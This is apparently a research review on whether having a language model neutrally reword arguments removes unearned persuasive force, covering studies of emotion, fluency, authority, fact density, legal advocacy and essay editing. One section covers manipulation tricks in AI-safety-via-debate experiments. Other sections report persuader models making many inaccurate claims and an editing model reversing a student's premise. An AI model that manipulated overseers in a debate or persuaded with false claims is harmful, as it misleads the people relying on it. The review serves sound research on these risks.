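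In every source, between 54% and 62% of the rankings stayed the same when the emotional intensity changed. In the three parliamentary sources, emotion made an argument more convincing more often than less convincing, by 8 percentage points on average. On the debating site, emotion helped in about 18% of cases and hurt in about 18%. In the German collection, it helped in 14% and hurt in 30%. Chen and Eger suggest this may be because the collection's topics require factual evidence.

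The other 38% to 46% of judgments can't all be attributed to emotion, because people also change their answers for no particular reason. The experiment didn't measure how often this happens, since no one was asked to judge the same pair twice. The noise is probably considerable, because all five judges agreed on the more convincing argument in only about one comparison in ten.

Even the 8-point difference may partly come from the scoring. A change in someone's ranking counts as emotion having helped if they had ranked the emotional original higher, and as emotion having hurt if they had ranked it lower. Suppose that 60 people in 100 prefer the emotional original, 40 prefer the plain one, and a quarter of each group change their minds at random. The score would be 15 cases of emotion helping and 10 of it hurting, although emotion had no effect.

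The published rates also combine removing emotion with adding it, whereas a rewriter under the proposal would only remove it. Chen and Eger measured how emotional people found each version, on a scale from −1 to 1. Removing emotion lowered the score by 0.36 to 0.70 in the parliamentary sources. In the German collection, removing emotion lowered the score by only 0.08, while adding it raised the score by 0.68. The finding that emotion hurt in the German collection probably comes mostly from arguments that GPT-4o had made more emotional, so it is weak evidence about the effect of removing emotion.

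Three crowdworkers rated each of 50 pairs of original and reworded texts from 1 to 5 for similarity of content. The average was 4.5, where 4 means the same claims with minor differences in detail and 5 means that only the style or tone differs. Although this is a good score, GPT-4o was instructed to rephrase the text while keeping its stance, topic, style and length, with no instruction to keep the evidence the same.

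Chen and Eger print two examples in full, and in both the rewording lost evidence. One is a speech about British support for Ukrainians. In the original, an association of Ukrainians in Britain had "received millions in donations", but the unemotional version has only "financial contributions". Chen and Eger use this example to illustrate emotion making an argument more convincing. But the speech was about the scale of public support, so a reader could reasonably find the unemotional version less convincing because it leaves out the amount.

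The other example, an argument that sharks can get cancer, illustrates emotion making an argument less convincing. The evidence in the plain original is that scientists have found cancer in sharks, which settles the question if true. The emotional rewording describes sharks as majestic and misunderstood but doesn't mention the scientists. Readers who preferred the original therefore had a good reason unrelated to emotion.

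These two examples show that a reworded argument can lose its best piece of evidence even when the average is 4.5, so researchers need to check the particular text before attributing a change in its convincingness to the wording. Two examples are too few to show how common such losses were.

Chen and Eger also gave the comparisons to 11 language models. The models' rankings stayed the same about as often as people's did, in 48% to 68% of cases, and for most models, emotion also helped more often than it hurt. But their judgments of individual pairs matched people's only at chance or slightly above it, so a developer could not use these models to predict which rewordings would change a human reader's mind.

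### When a language model writes up someone's opinion

A rewriter can also introduce new cues. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a second paragraph for the same person, based on the writer's numerical rating of the proposal, bullet points giving reasons, or the finished paragraph. Writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion, but in 77% of cases they changed nothing.

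Another 10,017 people, who didn't know that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 attributes. Röttger and colleagues define *distortion* as the systematic difference between how readers perceive a person's own text and the AI-assisted version. On scales from 0 to 100, AI assistance made writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme. Their paragraphs seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative.

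Distortion in this sense is a change in readers' impressions, so it differs from semantic drift. A rewording could keep every premise and still make the writer sound surer, or drop a premise without readers noticing.

Most of these AI paragraphs were not rewordings, since a model that receives only a rating has to invent the reasons. In one condition, however, the model received the whole paragraph with an instruction to "rewrite" it without changing its length. The average distortion in how the writer came across, measured over 20 scales, was 4.8 points, about half the 10.2 points found when the model worked from bullet points. An instruction to "improve" the paragraph gave 6.0.

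Across the whole experiment, AI assistance also raised apparent confidence unevenly, adding 18.3 points for people whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile of apparent confidence and 2.6 points for those at the 90th. If confident wording reflects how sure the writer is, narrowing this gap makes the wording less informative. Röttger and colleagues found some evidence of this when they compared readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves. The impressions were less accurate for the AI-assisted text.

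In a follow-up with 769 new writers, instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance reduced the increase in apparent extremity only from 7.4 points to 6.2, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase fell to 3.4 points when the model wrote several candidates and selected the one that other models, trained on readers' ratings, predicted would seem about as extreme as the writer's own text. This method also cut the gains in apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each, and writers liked the results less. The smaller gain in confidence is an advantage when the goal is to remove unearned confidence from an argument.

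Röttger and colleagues then tested persuasion on a selection of the same texts. They took pairs of a person's own paragraph and the AI version written from that person's bullet points, excluding pairs where the writer preferred their own. For each pair, they averaged the absolute difference in ratings across the 20 scales. They kept the 200 pairs with the largest average and the 200 with the smallest, for 800 paragraphs in total.

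Each of 7,996 new readers saw five texts: one human and one AI paragraph from the low-distortion pairs, one of each from the high-distortion pairs, and an off-topic text on a subject such as coral reefs. They rated their agreement with the relevant proposal from 0 to 100 before and after each text. In a separate experiment, 802 readers decided how much of 20 pence to entrust to a paragraph's author, who would supposedly receive triple that amount and could return some of it.

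| Pairs | Extra persuasion from the AI version | Extra money entrusted |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.41 points | 1.56p |
| Low distortion | No detectable difference | 0.58p |
| High distortion | 2.87 points | 2.49p |

If, hypothetically, the human paragraphs moved readers 5 points further than the text about coral reefs did, the high-distortion AI versions would have a retained force of (5 + 2.87)/5, or about 1.57. Rewording reduces persuasion only if this figure is below 1.

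The design doesn't establish that the AI versions persuaded people by making writers seem more confident and competent. The model had to turn notes into an argument and may have added reasons in the process. Readers rated the AI paragraphs as far more informative, and other research finds that information density matters a great deal for AI persuasion.

No one assigned distortion at random. AI assistance changed readers' impressions most when the person's own writing was weak, so the high-distortion pairs probably contain many poor human paragraphs. A competent paragraph would be more persuasive than those, whether a person or an AI wrote it. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to write high- and low-confidence versions of the same argument and check that both contain the same reasons.

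In the low-distortion pairs, readers' impressions of the AI version were close to their impressions of the original, and the two persuaded about equally well, even though the AI had written its version from notes. Changing the words therefore doesn't automatically weaken an argument. A rewriter who wants to make an argument less persuasive has to change the impression it gives readers, and language models without specific instructions tend to change it in ways that increase persuasion.

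### Ease of reading

People can mistake ease of reading for truth. In the founding experiment, reported in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were either easy or hard to read on a white background, and asked whether each statement was true. People judged the harder statements true at the rate expected by chance and the easier ones significantly more often, although the colour had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

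Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008), in *Discrepant Fluency Increases Subjective Truth*, again found that easy-to-read statements seemed truer, provided that the statements before them had been harder to read. People may therefore respond more to a change in ease than to ease itself.

Both experiments used one-line facts that most participants had to guess at. Someone reading a page of argument has much more to go on, so the effect could well be smaller. The experiments also varied how easily people could see the words, whereas rewording changes how easily people can follow them. The 9.5-point gain in clarity that Röttger and colleagues measured is closer to the effect of rewording, though it includes paragraphs that a model wrote from notes.

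If a language model rewords only one of two clumsy arguments, the reworded one has an unfair advantage when an evaluator compares them. The finding by Hansen and colleagues suggests a simple precaution, which is to put every argument through the same rewriter so that the evaluator meets no sudden changes in how easy the text is to read. This would equalise fluency without removing it. It would help less if the evaluator reads only one argument and compares it with everything else they have read that day.

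The reverse idea, making arguments harder to read so that people think more carefully, has a poor record. An early experiment found that students solved more trick maths problems when the font was hard to read. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled that experiment with sixteen replication attempts in *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* and found no effect. Deliberately awkward rewording would probably annoy readers without making them think more carefully.

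### Authority and confidence

The classic experiment on source expertise is unusually relevant because it also varied the quality of the arguments. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981), 145 students heard a recorded case for requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some were told that the case came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, and others that it came from a class at a local high school. Some heard strong arguments, which relied on statistics and other data, and others heard weak ones, which relied more on opinion and anecdote. Some were told that the exam might begin the following year, when it would affect them, and others that it might begin in ten years.

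Students who expected to sit the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments. Students it would never affect had less reason to think hard, and they responded mainly to the expertise of the source.

Later work supports the part about argument quality, with some reservations. Johnson and Eagly (1989), in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*, combined experiments of this type and found that people with a stake in the outcome were more persuaded by strong arguments but less consistently put off by weak ones. A related finding, that people who enjoy thinking are more sensitive to argument quality, failed to replicate in the large project *Many Labs 3* (2016), but Luttrell, Petty and Xu (2017) reproduced it in *Replicating and Fixing Failed Replications* after changing the procedure.

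Someone paid to grade hundreds of arguments is probably more like the students whom the exam would never affect. A rewriter who deletes "according to the Carnegie Commission" removes what such a grader relies on most, but the grader won't necessarily start examining the arguments. The uninvolved students gave less attention to argument quality, and removing a name wouldn't give them a stake in the exam. They might use another shortcut instead, such as length.

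A writer can also sound authoritative without credentials by sounding sure. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader, either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for succeeding. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer to each question. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers and knew that the advice might be unhelpful. They chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% of the time with a human.

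An analysis of the messages suggests that Claude may have done better than the human persuaders because it expressed more conviction. This is a correlation, and Claude and the humans wrote different messages, which could also differ in knowledge, length, polish and choice of reasons. To isolate conviction, an experimenter would have to vary only how sure the same message sounds.

That experiment would also expose a problem with rewording. A rewriter who adds "probably" or "perhaps" to an overconfident message changes what it claims, even if the change is sensible. Faithful rewording can therefore delete empty assurances but not add the hedges an honest author would have used.

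### Verdicts on debates

One proposal for supervising AI systems is to have two models argue for opposite answers while a person decides which one wins. The hope is that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one against an opponent that looks for mistakes. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetorical tricks undermine that advantage.

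The experiment used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both sides presented facts from the story and replied to each other. Language models wrote four ordinary debates and 64 in which one side used one of four manipulations. In half of those 64, the side using the manipulation accused the culprit, and in the other half it accused the innocent suspect. Each of 369 participants read one debate and chose a suspect, with a small bonus for choosing correctly.

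Participants chose the manipulated side about 59% of the time, 8.6 percentage points above an even split (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2 points). However, the four manipulations changed the text in very different ways, and rewording could have removed only some of them.

| Manipulation | What the manipulated side did | Shift towards it | Would faithful rewording remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
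| Jargon | Described ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 points | Yes |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one early fact as the standard for judging the rest | 9.2 points | Partly |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason and the facts behind it | 11.1 points | No |
| Fallacies | Used faulty inferences, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points | Mostly no |

Jargon is the clearest case. One of the model sentences contains the phrase "localized temporal inconsistency" about a witness's account, and a rewriter could say instead that the witness gave one wrong time. To remove anchoring, a rewriter could cut the repeated references to the first fact. But if the speaker claims that this fact outweighs everything else, that claim is part of the argument and has to stay.

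The manipulation called "verbosity" gave readers another relevant reason as well as more words. Being persuaded by a relevant reason isn't obviously a bias, and a rewriter who removed it would distort the argument.

When an argument contains a fallacy, a rewriter might remove it. In one of the model examples, the argument is that a defendant meant to mislead the police because his explanation was dishonest. This is circular, because "dishonest" already means that he intended to mislead. If the rewriter changes "dishonest" to "false", the argument becomes an inference from a false statement to an intention to deceive, which is still weak but no longer circular. The evaluator would then be judging a better argument than the author made.

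None of the four shifts was statistically significant on its own. The estimate for jargon comes from 75 readers of manipulated debates and is compatible with anything from 4 points against the manipulated side to 18 points in its favour. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its evidence about wording. The combined result shows that something in this mixture of wording, structure, extra reasons and bad reasoning sways people, but not how much of the effect came from wording.

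The combined result is harder to apply to ordinary debates for two reasons. First, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested the manipulated debates on six language models before showing them to people, and kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The tricks were therefore selected because they worked. Second, the tricks seem to have helped only the second speaker, although this could be chance because only 72 people read an ordinary debate. In the ordinary debates, 70.8% of participants chose the side that spoke first, compared with 66.9% when that side was manipulated and 49.7% when the other side was. The combined result of 8.6 points is half the difference between the last two figures.

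The order of speaking seemed to matter even more. Participants chose correctly 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first, and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Rewording wouldn't affect that bias. But each story had a fixed order, with the culprit's accuser first in two stories and second in the other two, so the stories where the accuser spoke first may just have been easier to solve.

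### Whether readers judge better

The main question about rewording is whether it helps readers tell good arguments from bad ones, and none of the results so far answers it. People's ratings of arguments about refugees or vaccination can't be checked against correct answers. The 1981 exam experiment did separate strong arguments from weak ones, but research in that tradition counts an argument as strong if test readers respond to it with mostly favourable thoughts. That measures what convinces people who are paying attention, so a sufficiently clever bad argument would count as strong.

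The quiz has an answer key, and the published figures allow a rough calculation of discrimination. Here it is the gap between how often people followed advice towards the right answer and how often they followed advice towards the wrong one:

| Persuader | Followed towards right answer | Followed towards wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 49.8 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 42.9 points |

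The more persuasive speaker gained 3.5 points when it was right and 10.3 when it was wrong, so quiz takers became about 7 points worse at telling good advice from bad. Part of this may be because people already followed good advice 85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. This pattern would still make rewording worthwhile if the extra persuasion came from style. If it came from Claude's skill at inventing plausible reasons for wrong answers, a faithful rewording would preserve those reasons, and the gap between how often people followed good and bad advice would stay at about 43 points.

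The debates also had right answers, but participants could barely tell which side was right. They identified the culprit in 51.4% of ordinary debates and 51.5% of manipulated ones, when guessing would give 50%. The design would produce no difference even if the tricks worked perfectly, because they helped the honest side as often as the mistaken one.

Noticing the tricks didn't make people more accurate either. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else who read a manipulated debate, but the two groups found the culprit at almost the same rate (52% and 51%). The question about bias came after the verdict, so some of the 88 may have labelled a side as biased because they had already rejected it. But if noticing a trick did make them suspicious, they became equally suspicious of manipulated arguments for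 the truth and for a falsehood. Removing the trick from the text could likewise make arguments less persuasive without improving readers' judgement.

One of the stories suggests that rewording would have to preserve the details that serve as evidence. A guest has stolen a diamond necklace from a bedroom, and the important clue is the marks her pointed heels left in the carpet. The innocent suspect is a colonel with large coat pockets. Of the participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence, 29 out of 34 chose correctly, compared with 4 of the 16 others. Removing the courtroom vocabulary while keeping the heel marks might have helped, but changing "pointed heels" to "shoes" would have removed the reason to suspect her.

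Participants in the debates could also get the right answer without recognizing which arguments were sound, since anyone who accepted a fallacious case against the real culprit counted as correct. A direct test of rewording would start with sound arguments and make a flawed copy of each, for example by breaking one step in the reasoning. Readers would then see either the sound argument or its flawed copy, in original or reworded form, and judge whether the conclusion follows.

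Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose that rewording works as well as the invented Rewording A, which lowered acceptance of sound arguments from 80% to 70% and of unsound ones from 60% to 40%. With *n* verdicts in each of the four groups, the standard error of that 10-point improvement in discrimination is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85}{n}}$$

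To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point improvement at the usual 5% threshold, the standard error must be no more than 10/2.8, or about 3.6 points. That takes about 670 verdicts per group and almost 2,700 in all, each from a different reader. The debate experiment had 369. Recruiting enough readers is feasible, since the persuasion test of AI writing collected about 32,000 readings of political paragraphs. It is harder to write enough arguments that are indisputably sound or unsound, with flaws that some readers will miss.

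## Experiments that vary the facts and reasons offered

A faithful rewording keeps an argument's facts and reasons, so it also keeps whatever persuasive force they have. If most of the argument's force comes from them, even a perfect rewording will persuade evaluators about as much as the original did. Researchers have estimated how much of the force comes from facts and reasons by varying those a persuader offers, as well as the wording.

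### Conversations packed with facts

The largest body of evidence comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Across three experiments covering 707 issues, 42,357 people took part a total of 76,977 times.

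The researchers gave the model one of eight instructions at random. The simplest was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, draw out the person's own views first, or offer plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to offer facts worked best, moving people by 10.60 points compared with 8.34 for the simplest instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out people's views both did worse than the simplest instruction.

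Hackenburg and colleagues define *information density* as the number of fact-checkable claims the model makes in a conversation. Across the eight instructions, density correlated with persuasion at 0.77, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. A broader analysis that also compared models and training methods found that density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

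These results come from conversations, while a rewriter works on a finished text. In the same project, people also read a 200-word message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which moved them by 6.1 and 6.9 points respectively. Conversations with those models were 41% and 52% more persuasive, so some of a conversation's force comes from the exchange itself.

*Just the Facts* (2026) tested the role of facts more directly, in conversations meant to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments, belief fell by 3.81 points. When it could offer facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade, belief fell by 11.62 points, with no detectable difference from the standard version, in which the AI was told to persuade and could also use facts and counterarguments. A neutral rewording would probably resemble the version with facts but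 no instruction to persuade, which suggests that on this subject it could be about as persuasive as the original argument.

The other comparison suggests that persuasion without evidence achieves about a third of the effect. The true share may be lower, because the figures are simple before-and-after changes. If belief would have fallen by 1 point anyway, the share would be 2.81/10.62, or about a quarter.

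Newer models may rely on facts even more. The chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) made 2.01 checkable claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The 2026 study used the same persuasion prompt and a subset of the same issues. The newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but nobody tested the two models in the same experiment.

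### False claims

Many of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. By that standard 81% were accurate. The share was lower when the more persuasive models had the instruction to offer facts:

| Model | Accurate claims, told to offer facts | Accurate claims, other instructions |
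|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction made 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of those claims were inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. The most persuasive combinations therefore made about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

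A faithful rewriter keeps all seven. It may also make them more believable, if the original's boastful tone would have put a careful reader on guard. Finding them requires a fact-check by someone who can consult sources, as well as the fidelity check.

The false claims don't seem to be especially persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, persuasion didn't rise significantly, but this is weak evidence because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Better evidence comes from all three experiments, in which conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

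*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones, presumably because people can't tell them apart in conversation.

### Legal advocates with and without the real arguments

A philosophical argument may contain hardly any checkable facts. Hard legal questions are a closer comparison, since competent judges disagree about them and much depends on the quality of the reasons. Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. Four advocate models wrote arguments for both sides. Judge models, in 20 set-ups, then read the facts of a case with one argument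 from each side and picked a winner. Three of the four advocate models also served as judge models.

The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. The pairings were random, so an advocate would win about half the time if judges ignored the quality of the arguments.

Suttle and Lillis tested whether strong advocates had better points or merely put them better. They had every advocate write with only the facts and the central legal question, and also with a summary of the arguments from the real case added. If strong advocates win by thinking of better points, giving everyone the same good points should narrow the gap between strong and weak advocates. The gap was narrower with the summary in 14 of the 20 set-ups, but the change was not statistically significant in any set-up.

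They then had the same model argue against itself, with the summary on one side only:

| Judge | GPT-4o with summary won | GPT-5.1 with summary won |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 52% |
| DeepSeek | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 54% |

The side with the summary won more often in all eight comparisons, but only the 68% result was significant on its own. Suttle and Lillis calculate that the probability of eight wins out of eight by chance is 0.004. This treats the eight results as independent, but all four judges heard the same two advocates on the same 15 cases, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. The summary helped GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, more than GPT-5.1, which is at least consistent with content mattering.

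The small effect of adding the real arguments doesn't show that the rest of a strong advocate's advantage is style. GPT-5.1 may have already worked out most of those arguments from the facts, so the summary added little. It may also be better at deciding which points deserve the most space and how they apply to the case. Passing both advocates' arguments through the same neutral rewriter would be a more direct test. If GPT-5.1 still beat GPT-4o as often as before, its advantage would lie mostly in what it argued.

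Making more arguments didn't reliably help advocates persuade these judges. The number of separate arguments had a significant effect on win rates in eight of the 20 set-ups, and in three of those the advocate who made fewer arguments won more often. GPT-5.1 was the most persuasive advocate but averaged 3.8 arguments per submission, compared with 4.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The relation between density and persuasion found in conversations with people may therefore not hold for model judges.

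It is also unclear whether the winning arguments were better. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, when chance alone would have produced about 90 agreements. Neither ranked GPT-4o as the least persuasive, although the model judges consistently did.

### Explanations that mislead model judges

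*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that rhetoric can matter very little. Fourteen models received an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. Sometimes the answer came with an explanation, which was either a plain justification, a trace of step-by-step reasoning, or an argument that used one of 41 persuasion techniques.

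Three language models, two of which were also among the judges, rated how rhetorical each kind of persuasive argument was. Across the 41 kinds, the ratings had no correlation with how far the arguments misled the judges into accepting wrong answers. Plain explanations misled them just as much:

| What came with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
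| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% | 19.1 points |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% | 17.1 points |
| Reasoning trace | 88.3% | 71.4% | 16.9 points |
| Persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% | 17.3 points |

A model wrote the persuasive arguments by rewriting the reasoning traces. Adding rhetoric to a trace did not make it more misleading, so removing the rhetoric would probably not make it less misleading. The judges did need support for the particular answer. Generic text made them slightly less willing to accept answers, and reasoning taken from a different question made them much less willing.

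This is evidence against rewording as a protection for model judges, but the test of rhetoric was mild. Even the most rhetorical kind of argument scored just under 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges could also compare each explanation with an image. Rhetoric might matter more for philosophical arguments, where the evaluator usually has only the text.

### Choosing facts and wording them

A persuader with a fixed set of true facts can leave some out, or include them all and describe them favourably. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured these separately. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to join a health plan, and gave models six facts about it, three favourable and three adverse. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Their selection score is

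$$\text{selection} = \frac{\text{favourable facts included}}{3} - \frac{\text{adverse facts included}}{3}$$

A score of 0 is balanced, and 1 means the summary contains all the favourable facts and none of the adverse ones. Across 12 model set-ups, having a goal raised this score by less than 0.01 on average. The goal had more effect on the order of the facts, with favourable facts coming before adverse ones about 11 percentage points more often. The largest effect was on framing. Giannouris and colleagues scored the wording of each fact as −1, 0 or 1, where 1 favours the institution's goal, and having a goal raised the average by 0.20. In one summary, a family's maximum yearly cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900".

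Two human annotators compared neutral and goal-directed summaries, with all six facts in front of them. They found the goal-directed summary more favourable than the evidence warranted in 56% of their judgements on the 25 pairs with the most distortion, compared with 14% on the 25 pairs with the least.

So far this favours rewording, because a rewriter can delete "just" and change the order of the facts. But models in *JANUS* had little opportunity to be selective, because they were asked to summarise only six short facts and leaving one out would be conspicuous. Even so, the share of summaries with all six facts fell from 97% to 93% when there was a goal. An author writing about drug policy or animal minds chooses from hundreds of facts, and the evaluator does not see the full list.

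One of the scenarios shows what happens when the author does select. A 60-year-old is comparing retirement investments, and these are the facts about Fund F01:

| Favourable | Adverse |
|---|---|
| It returned 8.2% a year over three years | Its largest one-year fall in the last decade was 18% |
| It made a payment to investors in 11 of the last 12 quarters | Its expense ratio, the yearly charge, is 1.45% |
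| It holds 140 securities in 9 sectors | The version with lower fees requires a two-year holding period |

An invented sales pitch might run:

> Your retirement deserves the best! Fund F01 has delivered a superb 8.2% a year over the past three years. It has rewarded investors in 11 of the last 12 quarters, and it holds an impressive 140 securities across 9 sectors. Choose Fund F01.

And a neutral rewording:

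> Fund F01 returned 8.2% a year over the past three years. It made a payment to investors in 11 of the last 12 quarters. It holds 140 securities in 9 sectors. The client should therefore choose Fund F01.

Every factual sentence in the rewording is true, and a fidelity check would find nothing lost from the pitch. Its selection score is still 1 because it omits all three adverse facts. Someone with $100,000 in savings would want to know that a fall like the worst one would cost them $18,000 if it came just before retirement, and that the charge is about $1,450 a year. A rewriter who has only the pitch doesn't know these facts, and adding them would go beyond restating the author's argument.

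The rewording may even be more misleading than the original. The exclamation mark and the word "superb" made it obvious that someone was selling the fund, so a sensible reader would have wondered what the pitch left out. The rewording reads like an independent summary. An evaluator should therefore know that a reworded text is one side's case, and should ideally also read a case from the other side, which can expose missing facts if the opponent knows them.

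### Good reasons or the appearance of support

The evidence from political conversations suggests, but doesn't prove, that facts account for much of the persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the instructions, so telling the models to offer facts did make them more persuasive. But they didn't randomly assign the number of claims, and the same instruction could also have made the models sound more confident or organise their points better, either of which could have increased persuasion.

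Even if the claims were responsible, they may have persuaded readers by giving them reasons to accept the conclusion, or by making the text look well researched. A text full of figures can look well researched even to someone who doesn't consider what the figures imply. The density of claims would then be a cue to authority, even though it is part of the content. The same question remains open for the study by Röttger and colleagues, in which readers found the AI-written opinions more informative and more persuasive.

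Existing results don't settle whether claims persuade through their content or their appearance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion than the number of words, so length alone is an unlikely explanation. Accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than all claims did, but this isn't clear evidence for appearance, because a reader who believes a false claim treats it as a reason, just as they would a true one.

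One version of the AI in *Just the Facts* had to be concise. It made about a third fewer claims, 17.7 per conversation, but was not detectably less persuasive. At 0.30 points per claim, making about nine fewer claims should reduce the effect by only 2.7 points, which would be hard to detect in an experiment of that size.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding facts that look equally impressive but differ in whether they support the conclusion. It might start with a short argument for replacing a city's night buses with vans. Readers would see one of four versions at random, and the last three would be equally long. The shifts in opinion are invented:

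| Version | Added to the short argument | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Nothing | 5 points |
| Padded | Nine sentences with no checkable claims | 5 points |
| Irrelevant facts | Nine precise facts with no bearing on the conclusion, such as the number of bays at the depot | 7 points |
| Relevant facts | Nine equally precise facts that support the conclusion | 11 points |

With these numbers, the appearance of support adds 2 points (7 − 5) and the reasons add another 4 (11 − 7). If the irrelevant facts persuaded as well as the relevant ones, the appearance of support would explain the whole gain. Before the experiment, a separate group of readers would have to judge each fact on its own to confirm that the irrelevant ones give no support and that both sets seem equally precise.

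Irrelevant facts might also annoy readers, which would lead the experiment to underestimate how much the appearance of support persuades them. A fifth version could avoid this by saying that nine findings from the city's transport data support the change, without listing them. But a reader who trusts the author can reasonably treat the existence of nine findings as some evidence, so this version could overestimate the effect. The true effect probably lies between the two estimates.

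A rewriter could remove the 2 points due to appearance by deleting facts that have no bearing on the conclusion, but would have to judge relevance and might delete a real reason by mistake. The 4 points due to relevant facts should remain after any faithful rewording. Whether those facts ought to persuade anyone depends on what the author left out, so the experimenter could next show the same readers the strongest facts against the vans. If the original nine facts were a fair sample of the evidence, the opposing facts should move readers back only a little.

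## What rewriters change in argumentative essays

A language model that restates an argument may drop evidence, soften a claim or add a new reason. GPT-4o dropped evidence in both rewordings that Chen and Eger printed, but two examples can't show how common this is. Student essays offer more material, because researchers can compare a model's version with the student's draft and with the student's unaided revision.

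### Eighty-six essays on self-driving cars

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, used 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece, received comments from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the first drafts to three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, both with and without the expert's comments. They used five instructions:

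| Label | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|
| General | Revise the essay |
| Minimal | Rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count |
| Grammar | Revise the essay for grammar |
| Completion | Treat the text as a first paragraph and finish the essay |
| Expansion | Expand on the ideas with more detail and depth |

The label "minimal" is misleading. The paper describes these edits as making only necessary corrections, but the prompt asks for a rewrite of about the same length. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether models follow a request for small changes. They are still the most relevant of the five here, since rewriting a text at its original length is close to rewording it. However, the prompt doesn't tell the model to keep the content, whereas the proposal would.

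### Edits that change the argument

One student concluded that the country might not be ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku had the grammar instruction, but it changed three parts of the passage:

| Student's draft | Claude Haiku's edit |
|---|---|
| "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" | "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" |
| "perhaps America is not ready" | "America is not ready", until it can implement the cars efficiently |
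| The transition would cause "lingering tension" | The tension would last until production costs fall |

The first change reverses the premise. The model probably replaced two informal words with formal ones and put them in the wrong order. The second change drops "perhaps" and adds a condition, which turns doubt about whether the country should adopt the cars into a view about when it should. The edited argument also contradicts itself, because it argues for waiting on the grounds that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits. An evaluator who read only the edit would blame the student for the contradiction.

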